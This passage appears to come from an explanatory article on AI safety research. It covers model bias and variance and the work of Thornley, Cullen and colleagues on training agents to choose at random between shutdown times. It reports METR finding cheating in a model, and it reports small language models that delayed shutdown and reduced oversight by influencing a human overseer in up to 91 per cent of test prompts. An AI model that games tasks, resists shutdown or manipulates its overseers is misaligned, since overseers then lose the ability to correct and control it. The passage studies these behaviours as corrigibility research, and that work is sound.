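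The conclusion also depends on the target. The researchers chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing in them. They expect bias to dominate in settings where training has rewarded the wrong thing. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is a reminder that such settings exist. Open questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected, had no agreed target, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. Several answers to such a question might be equally acceptable.

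Averaging several answers to a question reduces the random part of a model's error. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions but not for actions that an agent can't undo. The models tested are from 2025, so the tests need repeating on later ones, particularly on long tasks that newer models can finish.

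### Training an agent to choose at random

By this measure, an agent that deliberately chooses at random between two outcomes looks incoherent if the target is only one of them. Thornley's shutdown proposal calls for such an agent, which should choose at random between running for a short time or a long time, but do its job well in either case.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train one. Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The agent played the same grid many times in a row, and for a coin of value c it received a reward of

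λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this running time, k is the number of running times available, and m is the most it could collect in that time. With λ at 0.9 and two running times, the multiplier in the first round is 1. In the second round, it is about 0.95 for repeating the first choice and 1.05 for switching. An agent that collects all it can therefore averages 2.00 over two rounds if it tosses a coin each time, but only 1.95 if it always makes the same choice. It would do better still by alternating, but the researchers prevent it from remembering earlier rounds.

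The agents get separate scores for usefulness and neutrality. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given how long it runs. *Neutrality* measures how random its choice of running time is, from 0 when it always chooses the same one to 1 when it chooses between two with equal probability. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks, trained with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C, and to the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The team tested these agents on grids or coin values that had not appeared in training.

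| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, same grid | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new coin values | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The neural networks trained with the new reward were more useful on unfamiliar grids, although those trained with the ordinary reward did better on familiar ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice stopped the networks from memorising the training grids.

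An agent can have a usefulness of 1.00 without collecting the highest possible total coin value. Over 1,000 test questions, the language model delayed shutdown and took the more valuable coin 436 times, and took the less valuable coin without delaying 564 times. If the coins were worth 4 and 2, the model would average 2.87 per question, while a model that always delayed would average 4, so its regret in total coin value would be 1.13 per question. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coin value would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. They chose their score because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer longer runs, which they want to avoid.

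The language model's choices look more like a preferential gap than indifference. The difference between the two coins varied from question to question, and an indifferent agent would have switched to whichever running time offered more. The model kept choosing nearly at random between running times, but it always took the better coin available within the one it chose.

The most direct test of shutdown was less successful. In 100 prompts, the model could reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. Models trained with the ordinary reward did so 91 per cent of the time, and those trained with the new reward 47 per cent. The reduction is large, but the option that kept human oversight also earned more for any given running time, so according to Thornley's theory an agent of the intended kind should always choose it. At least in this small model, random choice between outcomes that were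 certain had not produced the preferences that the theory requires under uncertainty.

A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the same way. Both models are still small and choose in simple settings. The team plans to test agents that use computers and websites, where it is harder to estimate how much an agent could achieve in a given time, but the reward formula needs only a rough estimate. In one experiment with the simple agents, the researchers did not correct for the most an agent could collect, and made one coin worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 throughout, though an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one of the two running times only 11 per cent of the time.
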